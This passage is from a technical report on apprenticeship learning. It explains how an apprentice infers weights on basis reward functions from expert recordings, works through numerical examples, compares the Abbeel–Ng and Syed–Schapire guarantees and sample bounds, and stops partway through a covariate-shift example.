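# Apprenticeship learning with basis rewards: inferring a weighted reward from an expert and choosing the apprentice's policy

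## The problem: acting well when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is the problem of getting an agent to act well in an environment when nobody can write down the reward exactly. The learner, or apprentice, has recordings of an expert acting in the same environment and a list of the things the reward depends on, without the weight of each. The problem is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. It overlaps with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the problem its current form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

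### Why rewards are hard to write down

Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Drivers can easily list these goals, but a reward function also needs a number for each one, on a common scale, so that a program can work out whether two more metres behind the car in front are worth a lane change. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify such a function. A description in English, such as their example that a driver maximises personal happiness, isn't enough, because a learning algorithm needs happiness as a function of the cars' positions and speeds.

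In practice, engineers guess a reward, watch the resulting behaviour, and adjust the guess. This can take a long time because an agent's behaviour is quite sensitive to how its designer describes the reward, as Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Nobody in this literature has measured how widespread the difficulty is. Abbeel and Ng base their claim about it on conversations with engineers in industry and on their own work with robots. Examples are easy to find, though. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person optimises when riding a bicycle. Parr also notes that in finance, where costs and rewards are real amounts of money, it is not obvious that anyone should learn the goal from behaviour.

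Demonstrating a task is often much easier than specifying its reward function. For example, a learner driver watches an instructor drive and is never given a reward function. The designer therefore does the easy part, listing the basis rewards, and their weights have to be inferred from recordings of the expert.

### The model and its terms

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

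- a finite set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state;
- a starting distribution, from which the first state comes;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s.

In apprenticeship learning everything on this list is available except the last item. (Abbeel and Ng let the reward depend on the state alone, and note that adding the action causes no further difficulty.)

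A stationary policy gives action probabilities that depend only on the current state, so they are the same whether the agent reaches that state at step 3 or step 300. It can randomize the agent's action at every step, whereas a mixed policy randomly selects one stationary policy at the start, which the agent then follows throughout.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts a little less than half, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted total reward,

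V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own random choices.

The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Its sum over all states and actions is 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), the sum of the rewards weighted by these expected discounted counts.

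### The value of a policy is a weighted sum

The driving example suggests the central assumption. Let R₁, …, R_k be the ingredients, each a known function of state and action, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a).

The known functions are the basis reward functions and the k unknown numbers are the weights. The basis value Vᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of the i-th basis reward under π, that is, the value π would have if Rᵢ were the whole reward. It follows that

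V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]
= Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π).

The first line substitutes the weighted sum for R. The second moves the weights outside the expectation, which is valid because expectation is linear and the weights are constants.

This identity splits the value of a policy into the basis values, which the apprentice can compute from the dynamics and the basis rewards, and the weights, which it cannot compute. Two policies with the same k basis values therefore have the same value whatever the weights are, even if they never take the same action. The identity also holds for mixed policies. If the draw picks policy πⱼ with probability λⱼ, each basis value of the mixture is the sum over j of λⱼ times the corresponding basis value of πⱼ.

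Abbeel and Ng use "features" for what this report calls basis reward functions, and "feature expectations" for basis values. Syed and Schapire kept "feature expectations" but called it a somewhat misleading abbreviation, since the quantity is cumulative and discounted as well as expected. A year later, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008), Syed, Bowling and Schapire switched to "basis reward functions" because they thought the name better conveyed what the functions are for.

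### A small example

Suppose an environment has one state, so every action leads back to it, and a discount factor of 0.9. There are two basis rewards, which could represent progress down the road and distance from other cars. The agent can choose from four actions. At each step, A gives (1, 0), B gives (0, 1), C gives (0.6, 0.6) and D gives (0, 0).

Always taking one action gives a value of 10 times that action's reward. The expert instead mixes actions, at each step taking C with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/10 and D with probability 7/30. Its occupancy measure is therefore about 6.67 for C, 1 for B, 2.33 for D and 0 for A, which adds up to 10. The first basis value is 6.67 × 0.6 = 4. The second is the same 4 from C plus 1 from B, which makes 5.

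| Policy | Average reward per step | Basis values (V₁, V₂) | Value if weights are (0.9, 0.1) | Value if weights are (0.1, 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 1 | 9 |
| Always C | (0.6, 0.6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Always D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | (0.4, 0.5) | (4, 5) | 4.1 | 4.9 |

The apprentice can fill in the basis values of the four actions exactly and estimate the expert's basis values from recordings, but it cannot determine which, if either, of the last two columns applies.

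With V₁ on the horizontal axis and V₂ on the vertical, the points that policies can reach fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). Every point inside is reachable because a mixed policy's values are the weighted average of its components' values. C's corner at (6, 6) lies beyond the line between A's and B's corners, since an equal mix of always A and always B gives only (5, 5), which is lower on both basis values. The two outer edges, from A's corner to C's and from C's to B's, lie on the lines 3V₁ + 2V₂ = 30 and 2V₁ + 3V₂ = 30. From a point on either edge, no policy can raise one basis value without lowering the other. At the expert's point, 3V₁ + 2V₂ is 22 and 2V₁ + 3V₂ is 23, so the point lies well inside the region.

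Larger problems have the same geometry, but nobody can list all the corners. With k basis rewards, the region lies in k-dimensional space, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, has 4 to the power 16,384 such policies.

The region depends only on the dynamics and the basis rewards. The weights set the direction in which value increases, and policies of equal value lie on a straight line perpendicular to that direction (in k dimensions, a flat surface).

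### What the apprentice has to achieve

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value. That goal is out of reach here, because which policy is best depends on the weights: under (0.9, 0.1) it is always A, under (0.1, 0.9) always B. The apprentice has a more modest task, to find a policy π_A with

V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E),

where π_E is the expert's policy and both sides use the same unknown weights. In the picture, the true weights draw a line through the expert's point (4, 5), and the apprentice must end up on that line or on its better side without knowing how it slopes. Always A would be a gamble, worth more than twice the expert's policy in one column of the table and about a fifth of it in the other.

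A solution always exists, since the expert's own policy satisfies the inequality. But the apprentice has only a finite number of recordings of that policy, and in any environment of realistic size they miss most of the states. Algorithms therefore usually guarantee the inequality only up to a small error ε.

The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng suppose an expert who tries to maximise the unknown reward "without necessarily succeeding". Comparing the apprentice with the expert makes sense even if the expert is poor, as long as both are scored with the same reward weights.

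### Copying, recovering, performing

People use "apprenticeship learning" loosely. Even Abbeel and Ng introduce it as a general name for learning from an expert, interchangeable with imitation learning or learning from demonstration. The term covers at least three different aims, and an algorithm that achieves one may do badly at another.

The most direct approach is to copy the expert's actions. A designer treats the expert's action in each recorded state as correct and fits a rule to these examples by supervised learning, a method usually called behaviour cloning. Its main weakness, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is that small errors take the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes more errors. They give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy that has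 learned to turn right at a particular intersection can fail at one the expert never passed. If the robot instead learns what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets missing from the recordings. Replaying the expert's exact path is also a problem in highway driving, because the traffic is different each time.

Abbeel and Ng tested a crude form of copying on the 128 by 128 grid. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with its own basis reward, and drew the true weights at random so that most were zero. The "mimic the expert" baseline repeated the expert's action in any state the expert had visited in the recordings, and moved at random elsewhere. Their own algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few recordings, far fewer than the baseline needed. The comparison favours their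 algorithm, which could plan with the true transition probabilities, was given basis rewards whose weighted sum was the true reward, and was scored on the best policy in the set it produced. The baseline used neither the dynamics nor the basis. But the set-up assumes that a designer can provide these extras, so the result fairly shows how much they help when they are available.

A more ambitious aim is to recover the reward function itself. Ng and Russell (2000) tried to do this from optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For problems with too many states to tabulate, they approximated the reward as a weighted sum of features. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), writes this sum as R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), with feature functions φ and weights α to be found. The key difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that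 many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

An imperfect expert can make the reward weights difficult to recover. In the running example, the expert's point lies inside the region, so for any nonzero weights, some other policy does better. Only the weights (0, 0) make this expert optimal.

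Abbeel and Ng's contribution was to require only that the apprentice perform well, without having to recover the expert's reward. By the identity, an apprentice whose basis values are close to the expert's has a value close to the expert's under every allowed choice of weights, so it doesn't need to learn the true weights. Their algorithm still uses an inverse reinforcement learning step to propose the next policy to try, but they noted that the weights it produces need not be the expert's.

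An apprentice can perform as well as the expert while acting very differently. In the example, a policy that takes A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.5 and D with probability 0.1 never takes the expert's favourite action. But it has the same basis values as the expert, (4, 5), so it performs as well as the expert under any weights. Some researchers also want the apprentice to act like the expert. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for a reward whose optimal policy is similar to the expert's. Syed and colleagues contrast that with apprenticeship learning, where the two policies can differ widely.

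The last piece of the set-up came from Syed and Schapire in 2007. They objected that an apprentice that reproduces the expert's basis values does only about as well as the expert, even when the expert does badly. (They call this "mimicking" the expert, although the apprentice matches basis values, not actions.) Abbeel and Ng had allowed weights of either sign, as long as their absolute values summed to at most one. Syed and Schapire required every weight to be zero or more and the weights to sum to one, so that more of any basis reward is never worse. Under this positive-weight assumption, an apprentice in the example can take C every time, because (6, 6) exceeds the expert's (4, 5) in both places. The apprentice then does better than the expert without having learned anything about how the two basis rewards trade off.

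## Choosing the basis rewards and the weights to allow

The designer of an apprentice must choose the basis rewards and the weights to allow on them before looking at any recordings. Abbeel and Ng allowed weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. With two basis rewards, these weights fill a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Syed and Schapire allowed only non-negative weights that sum to one, which form the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With k basis rewards, the diamond becomes a solid with 2ᵏ flat faces, and Syed and Schapire's weights form one of those faces. Mathematicians call the solid a ball because it contains every point within distance one of the origin, when distance means the sum of absolute values. They call the face a simplex.

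The limit on the size of the weights matters little. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies the value of every policy by the same constant, so it never changes which of two policies is better. A designer can therefore rescale any non-negative weights to sum to one, unless they are all zero. The important difference between the two sets is which signs they allow the weights to have.

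### What positive weights assert

A designer who requires positive weights assumes that, other things being equal, increasing any basis reward never lowers the true reward. Syed and colleagues noted that if one state-action pair then scores at least as high as another on every basis reward, its true reward is at least as high too. In the running example, this makes C better than D, since (0.6, 0.6) is higher than (0, 0) in both components, but it doesn't settle whether A or B is better. The same reasoning applies to whole policies, so an apprentice that exceeds the expert on every basis value also has a higher true value.

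Syed and Schapire use this in their maximin objective, which selects the policy whose smallest lead over the expert on any basis value is as large as possible. (A later section explains how to compute this policy.) In the example, the policy takes C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Its basis values are (5.4, 6.4) against the expert's (4, 5), a lead of 1.4 on each. Because the weights sum to one, its lead in true value is also 1.4, whatever the weights are.

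In practice the designer builds the sign into each basis reward, so that higher is meant to be better, as in the three basis rewards of Syed and Schapire's driving simulator. The collision reward was 0 when the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road reward was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed reward was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

Abbeel and Ng's simulator had 15 basis rewards with no such convention. Five indicated the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips as lanes, and ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in that lane, where a distance of zero meant a collision. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. In the reward behind the learned policy, the weight on collisions was −0.0767 for the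 nice style and 0.2340 for the nasty one. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but these look sensible. They also show that one basis can serve drivers with opposite aims if weights of either sign are allowed.

With Syed and Schapire's basis, an apprentice watching the nasty driver would infer that the driver was bad at avoiding cars, and would avoid them itself. This is an improvement only if the designer was right to assume that collisions are bad.

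### A longer list means less knowledge

Under the positive-weight assumption, Syed and colleagues treat k as a measure of how much the apprentice knows about the true reward. If k = 1, the only possible weight is 1, so the apprentice knows the reward and faces an ordinary MDP. At the other extreme, the designer lists one indicator for each state-action pair, a function equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. A policy's basis values are then its occupancy measure. This list is completely general (Abbeel and Ng note that it can express any reward function with their weights), but the apprentice knows essentially nothing about which policies are better.

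In the running example, with one indicator per action, the expert's basis values are 0 for A, 1 for B, 6.67 for C and 2.33 for D. The values sum to 10 for every policy, so an apprentice that takes one action more often than the expert must take another less often, and that other action may have all the weight. The only safe choice is to copy the expert by taking every action exactly as often.

Much shorter lists can have the same effect. In the gridworlds used by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and colleagues, each basis reward indicates one region of the grid. The agent is always in exactly one region, so the basis values of every policy sum to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can exceed the expert's value on every basis reward. Positive weights therefore don't guarantee an improvement over the expert. A designer who knows that distance from other cars is good could instead use overlapping indicators,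 such as "at least one car length away" and "at least two". With positive weights, more distance is then never worse, but the value of each extra length is still left open.

The number of basis rewards, k, is a rough measure. If the designer adds the average of the two basis rewards in the example as a third, nothing changes, because the apprentice's lead on the average is the average of its leads on the other two and so can't be smaller than both. If the designer instead lists only the first basis reward and the average, k is still two, but positive weights can only produce rewards in which the first original basis reward counts at least as much as the second. Under this restriction, the maximin policy is to take C every time, and the guaranteed lead rises from 1.4 to 1.5.

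A shorter list of basis rewards can also reduce the number of expert recordings needed. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, each of the 64 regions had only a one-in-ten chance of a non-zero weight. When they gave their algorithm the list of regions with non-zero weights, but not the weights themselves, it needed fewer recordings.

### Wrong signs, and how to allow for them

Suppose that the true weights in the example are (0.2, −0.8), so that distance from other cars counts against the driver, as it might in a convoy. The maximin policy is worth 0.2 × 5.4 − 0.8 × 6.4 = −4.04, and the expert's policy is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.2. The apprentice does 0.84 worse than the expert because it keeps a greater distance from other cars, which the designer wrongly assumed was good. A wrong sign does not always make the apprentice do worse than the expert. If the weights were (0.8, −0.2), the apprentice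 would do 0.84 better, because its gain on the first basis value would outweigh its loss on the second.

A designer who doesn't want to assume the sign of any weight can add the negative of each basis reward to the list. A weight of −0.8 on the second basis reward then becomes a weight of 0.8 on its negative, so all the weights are non-negative. Syed and Schapire also added a function that is zero everywhere, for a total of 2k + 1 basis rewards. It takes the remaining weight when the absolute values of the original weights sum to less than one. The zero function isn't necessary, because equal weights on a basis reward and its negative cancel out. Syed and colleagues left it out a year later and said that adding the negatives at most doubles k.

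The price is the guaranteed lead. With both signs on the list, the apprentice's leads over the expert in the example are

V₁ − 4, V₂ − 5, 4 − V₁ and 5 − V₂.

The smallest of these is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the apprentice's basis values are (4, 5). So the game value, the largest lead the apprentice can guarantee, is zero, and the maximin apprentice matches the expert. It no longer loses 0.84 under the weights (0.2, −0.8) or gains 1.4 under positive ones.

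Syed and Schapire advise including both versions of a basis reward whenever its sign is uncertain. This is reasonable, but doubling even one basis reward in this way forces the game value to zero. Suppose that the designer doubles only the second one. The smallest lead is then zero for every policy with V₂ = 5 and V₁ of at least 4. One such policy reaches (6.67, 5) by taking C five times in six and A otherwise, which is clearly better than the expert if the first sign is right. However, the maximin objective ranks it no higher than a policy that only matches the expert. To benefit from the signs the designer does know, the apprentice needs another rule for choosing among tied policies.

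### Units

Doubling a basis reward, say by measuring progress in half-kilometres instead of kilometres, does not change which reward functions the positive weights can produce, apart from their overall scale. It does change the maximin policy. If the designer doubles the first basis reward in the example, the expert's basis values become (8, 5). A policy that takes B with probability p and C otherwise then has leads of

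12(1 − p) − 8 = 4 − 12p and 6 + 4p − 5 = 1 + 4p.

The two leads are equal in the new units when p = 3/16, so the share of B rises from 10% to 18.75%. In the old units, this apprentice has basis values (4.875, 6.75). It still beats the expert on both, so it does better under every positive weighting, but its lead on the first has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.875 and its lead on the second has grown to 1.75. The new units double any lead on the first basis reward, so a smaller lead in the old units is enough to match the lead on the second.

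Choosing the units therefore sets trade-offs between the basis rewards, which the designer was hoping to avoid. In Syed and Schapire's driving basis, each of the three functions varies by 1/2 between its worst and best values. With equal weights, a moment in contact with another car lowers the reward as much as a moment at the lowest speed instead of the highest. Few people would accept that trade-off. Requiring every basis reward to lie between −1 and 1, as Syed and Schapire do, prevents extreme differences of scale but does not ensure that the units are right. Adding a constant to a basis reward is harmless because it changes the apprentice's basis value and the expert's by the same amount.

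### What the list leaves out

A basis can also omit something that matters. Suppose that each use of C does some harm h, such as wearing out the brakes, that no basis reward includes. The expert's expected discounted number of uses of C is 6.67 and the maximin apprentice's is 9, so the apprentice does 2.33h more harm. If h is more than 0.6, this cancels the supposedly guaranteed lead of 1.4. Harm that large would make C worse than D, and an expert who knew about it would be unlikely to take C two-thirds of the time. But the expert may not know about the harm, and smaller harms also reduce the lead.

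An apprentice can match the expert's basis values exactly and still do worse than the expert if the basis rewards leave out a harm. The earlier mix of A, B and D has the same basis values as the expert, (4, 5), but its expected discounted count of A is 4, while the expert never takes A. If A does 0.1 of unlisted harm each time, an apprentice using this mix ends up 0.4 worse than the expert.

The standard way to quantify such omissions is the representation error, the largest gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the basis rewards:

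ε_R = min over allowed w of max over (s, a) of | R(s, a) − Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s, a) |.

Syed and Schapire's guarantee for the apprentice includes a loss of 2ε_R/(1 − γ) for this error. A gap of at most ε_R at each step adds up to at most ε_R/(1 − γ) over a discounted lifetime. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the error lowers the apprentice's true value and raises the expert's. More recordings or more computation cannot reduce this term. Abbeel and Ng give a similar result for matching, with a loss of at most a constant times the largest gap.

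In the example, every positive weighting gives C a reward of 0.6, while its true reward is 0.6 − h, so the representation error is h. With γ = 0.9, the allowance for this error is 20h, which equals the lead of 1.4 when h is 0.07, but the real lead stays positive until h reaches 0.6. The bound is so pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible error at every step, whereas these two policies differ only moderately in how often they take C. A designer can rarely compute ε_R, because that requires the true reward.

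### Building or learning a basis

Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by calling for methods that construct and select features automatically. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes one early response, the FIRL algorithm, which is now mainly of historical interest. FIRL starts from a large collection of simple component features and builds logical conjunctions of the ones relevant to the expert's behaviour. Conjunctions matter because a weighted sum of "driving fast" and "near a police car" cannot express that speed is good except near the police.

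They tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts, a "lawful" driver and an "outlaw" whose speed depended on whether police cars were nearby. The table shows their results for the lawful driver. Maximum margin planning is the method of Ratliff and colleagues mentioned earlier, and its boosted version adds features by training classifiers.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from the expert's basis values | Average speed |
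| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted planning, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosted planning | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm barely beat a random policy. Levine and colleagues attribute boosted planning's weak result to the many irrelevant features in the collection, which that method cannot discard. The version started from a speed feature matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places, but in the videos it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the lawful expert did not do. These tests come from the paper that proposed FIRL, and the expert's rules in this task suit conjunctions. Still, they show that listing every feature doesn't make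 up for not knowing which ones matter. A year later, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a flexible statistical model that learns the reward as a non-linear function of the features, along with each feature's relevance. The value of a policy is no longer a weighted sum of k basis values, so guarantees that rely on that identity do not apply.

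Conjunctions don't help when the reward depends on the past. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) studied this in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a small office grid whose basis rewards indicated which marked tile the agent was on. In one task, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the office only if it had fetched coffee first. A reward that depends only on the tile must be the same at the office with or without coffee, so it is wrong by at least 1/2 in one of those cases. With γ = 0.9, the allowance for representation error would be at least 10, as large as the whole range of possible values for rewards between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, another standard method, learned to walk to a single location but failed on all four tasks with a required order. Saqur and colleagues' method succeeded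 on all four. It used the recordings to infer a small automaton that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached, then fitted separate weights for each stage.

A designer can also learn the basis from other tasks. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) did this with the BASIS algorithm in *Basis for Intentions*. It has two phases:

1. The agent practises several tasks in the same environment with known rewards. A neural network learns a shared set of basis rewards, with separate weights for each task, so that the weighted sums predict the rewards. It also learns successor features, which are basis values starting from a given state and action.
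2. The agent receives recordings of an expert pursuing a new goal. It starts from the average of the earlier weights and adjusts the weights and successor features to make the expert's actions likely, keeping the basis rewards fixed.

In a fruit-picking test, each practice task rewarded one kind of fruit, and the new expert wanted 80% red and 20% orange. With less than a third of the demonstrations, BASIS beat the final results of three competing methods. But after 10,000 demonstrations, its return was still 15 below the expert's return of 40. In a highway simulator, it kept to the expert's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the imitation method IQ-Learn. The approach requires practice tasks that cover whatever future experts may care about. It also drops the assumption that weights are positive, because the learned functions have no names and nobody can say in advance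 which are good.

A designer may not need a basis at all. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, point out that finding one is itself a non-trivial task, and instead ask the designer for a rough guess at the cost of every state-action pair (their agent minimises cost rather than maximising reward). Their algorithm then looks for a cost function under which the expert does nearly as well as possible, with a penalty for straying from the guess. They tested it on a shop that holds up to 15 units of stock, with true costs of 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and a selling price of 15. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. Given a guess of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the selling price, the apprentice learned the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels,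 where it ordered between one and two units.

Junca and Leiva also compared a search over all cost functions with a search over positive weights on the three natural basis costs, using an optimal expert and no penalty. The three-weight search converged faster. The two searches produced about equally good policies in small problems, but the unrestricted search did better in larger ones. They suggest that the three-weight search may have been too rigid to absorb random errors in the algorithm. This is weak evidence against using a basis, because the true cost had exactly the three-part form, so an exact solution with three weights would have been optimal. Also, without a penalty, an unrestricted search can only aim to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure, which is ideal when the expert is optimal but doesn't help improve on a poor expert.

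They also argue that a basis covering every cost function with entries between −1 and 1 would need 2 to the power |S||A| functions, where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. That is correct if the basis has to reproduce the size of each cost function as well as its shape. If only the ranking of policies matters, one indicator per pair and its negative are enough. The shop has 136 combinations of stock level and order, so it would need 272 functions instead of about 10⁴¹, though an apprentice with those 272 would again be copying the expert.

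## Recording the expert and estimating its basis values

The basis values of the expert in the running example, (4, 5), came straight from its policy. A real apprentice can't see that policy, so it has to estimate the basis values from recordings. Each recording is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that results when the expert acts from a randomly drawn starting state. The apprentice adds up the discounted basis rewards along each trajectory and averages the totals over all m trajectories:

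V̂ᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ⁽ʲ⁾, aₜ⁽ʲ⁾).

The index j numbers the trajectories, t runs over the H recorded steps from 0 to H − 1, and the hat marks an estimate. The formula contains neither the weights nor the transition probabilities.

### Cutting the recordings short

Basis values count rewards forever, but recordings stop. If every basis reward lies between 0 and 1, the missing steps can add at most

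γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ).

To keep this below a tolerance ε_H, Abbeel and Ng record ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ)))/ln(1/γ) steps. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 688 for γ = 0.99.

When the basis rewards are non-negative, cutting the recordings short always underestimates the expert's basis values. In the example, 20-step recordings give average estimates of (3.51, 4.39) instead of (4, 5), so the apprentice overestimates its lead over the expert by about half a point on each basis value. Longer recordings reduce this error, with averages of (3.96, 4.95) after 44 steps, but more recordings of the same length don't.

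### How many recordings are enough

The estimates also depend on luck. Abbeel and Ng calculated how many trajectories keep the effect of luck small:

1. The discounted total of one basis reward along a trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such independent numbers can stray from its expected value. With m trajectories, the chance of an error above τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m).
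2. The apprentice has k basis values to estimate. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k exp(−2τ²m). Mathematicians call this step the union bound.
3. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives m = ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²).

It remains to choose τ. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose basis values are within ε of the expert's in straight-line distance. They allow half of ε for the algorithm and half for the estimate. If each of the k estimates is off by at most ε/(2√k), the straight-line distance between the estimate and the truth is at most ε/2. So τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k), and the number of trajectories is

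m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The corresponding result from Syed and Schapire is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The factor k outside the logarithm no longer appears because Syed and Schapire's weights are positive and sum to one. The error in the expert's estimated value therefore can't exceed the largest error in any single basis value, however many basis values there are.

Syed and Schapire don't claim this as an advantage of their algorithm, though it looks like one. Citing a personal communication from Abbeel, they wrote that they believed this part of their analysis also applied to the earlier algorithm. Abbeel and Ng's weights have absolute values that sum to at most one, so an error of ε/2 in every basis value also changes the expert's value by at most ε/2. Only the algorithm's half of the error needs the straight-line distance, so the other half can use τ = (1 − γ)ε/2, which removes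 the k.

The two error parameters also mean different things. Abbeel and Ng's ε is the total shortfall the designer will accept. Syed and Schapire's ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting the errors from truncation, representation and imperfect planning, so it is at most ε/3. The table uses k = 2, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

| Formula | Error parameter | Trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
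| Abbeel and Ng | ε = 0.5 | about 7,000 |
| Syed and Schapire | ε′ = 0.5 | about 3,500 |
| Syed and Schapire, for a total error of 0.5 | ε′ = 1/6 | about 31,600 |

For the same total error, Syed and Schapire's formula gives a smaller number of trajectories only when there are more than nine basis rewards. Part of the difference arises because their basis rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and doubling the range quadruples the number of trajectories needed for the same precision.

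All these numbers are far larger than the running example requires. The expert there chooses its action independently at each step, so good and bad luck mostly cancel within a single trajectory. About ten recordings are enough to put both estimates within 0.5 of the truth with 95% probability, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 877. The inequality uses only the fact that each total lies between 0 and 10, so it must also hold for an environment where a coin toss at the start decides whether all later steps earn 1 or all earn 0. In that environment, with one basis reward, a designer needs about 380 recordings, and the inequality gives 738.

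Experiments have used far fewer recordings than the formulas give. For Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, with 64 basis rewards and γ = 0.99, their formula gives about 400,000 recorded trajectories for an error of 5 on a scale of 100, but the apprentice needed only a few. In their driving simulator, they used one recording per driving style.

### Estimates that no policy can match

The coin-toss environment also shows that an estimate may be impossible to match. The apprentice can't influence the coin, so every policy has a basis value of 5. If six of ten recordings happen to start with the good outcome, the estimate is 6, and a matching algorithm with a tolerance of 0.5 would never stop. In the longer version of their proof, Abbeel and Ng draw the smallest ball around the estimate that touches the reachable region and show that the algorithm converges to that ball. The maximin calculation still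 works with such an estimate, but it gives a game value of −1 when the true one is 0.

This can't happen in the running example, because the only randomness is in the expert's own choices, and an apprentice could repeat any recorded sequence of actions.

Unreachable estimates also complicate the argument for removing k from Abbeel and Ng's formula. The reachable point nearest the estimate in straight-line distance can have a larger maximum error across the basis values than the estimate does, and in the worst case the ratio grows with √k. Choosing the reachable point that minimizes the largest difference from the estimate on any basis value avoids this, because the maximum error then at most doubles.

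### When the recorded states are not the expert's

So far the recordings have been trajectories, in which states appear as often as the expert visits them. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) list several reasons why real data may differ. The expert may have started from different states than the apprentice will, or concentrated on the hardest parts of the task. The data may also be separate state-action pairs, as when someone shows an expert a series of situations and asks what to do in each. Researchers call this kind of difference covariate shift.

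A method that copies actions can use such data directly, but one that estimates basis values may estimate them incorrectly, because it treats each state's share of the data as the share of time the expert spends there. Doko and colleagues show this with an environment so small that the data include the expert's action in every state.

The environment has two states. In the first, action a₁ moves the agent to the second state with a small probability, here 0.01, and otherwise keeps it in the first. Action a₂ always moves it to the second state. The second state has only action a₁, which keeps the agent there. The agent starts in the first state 99% of the time. The expert always takes a₁, and the data consist of one example from each state. With one indicator basis reward per state-action pair, the basis values are again the occupancy measure. For γ = 0.9 they are as follows.

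| | First state, a₁ | First state, a₂ | Second state, a₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 9.08 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always a₂ in the first state | 0 | 0.99 | 9.01 |
| Estimate from the data | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Linear-programming apprentice | 5 | 0.45 | 4.55 |

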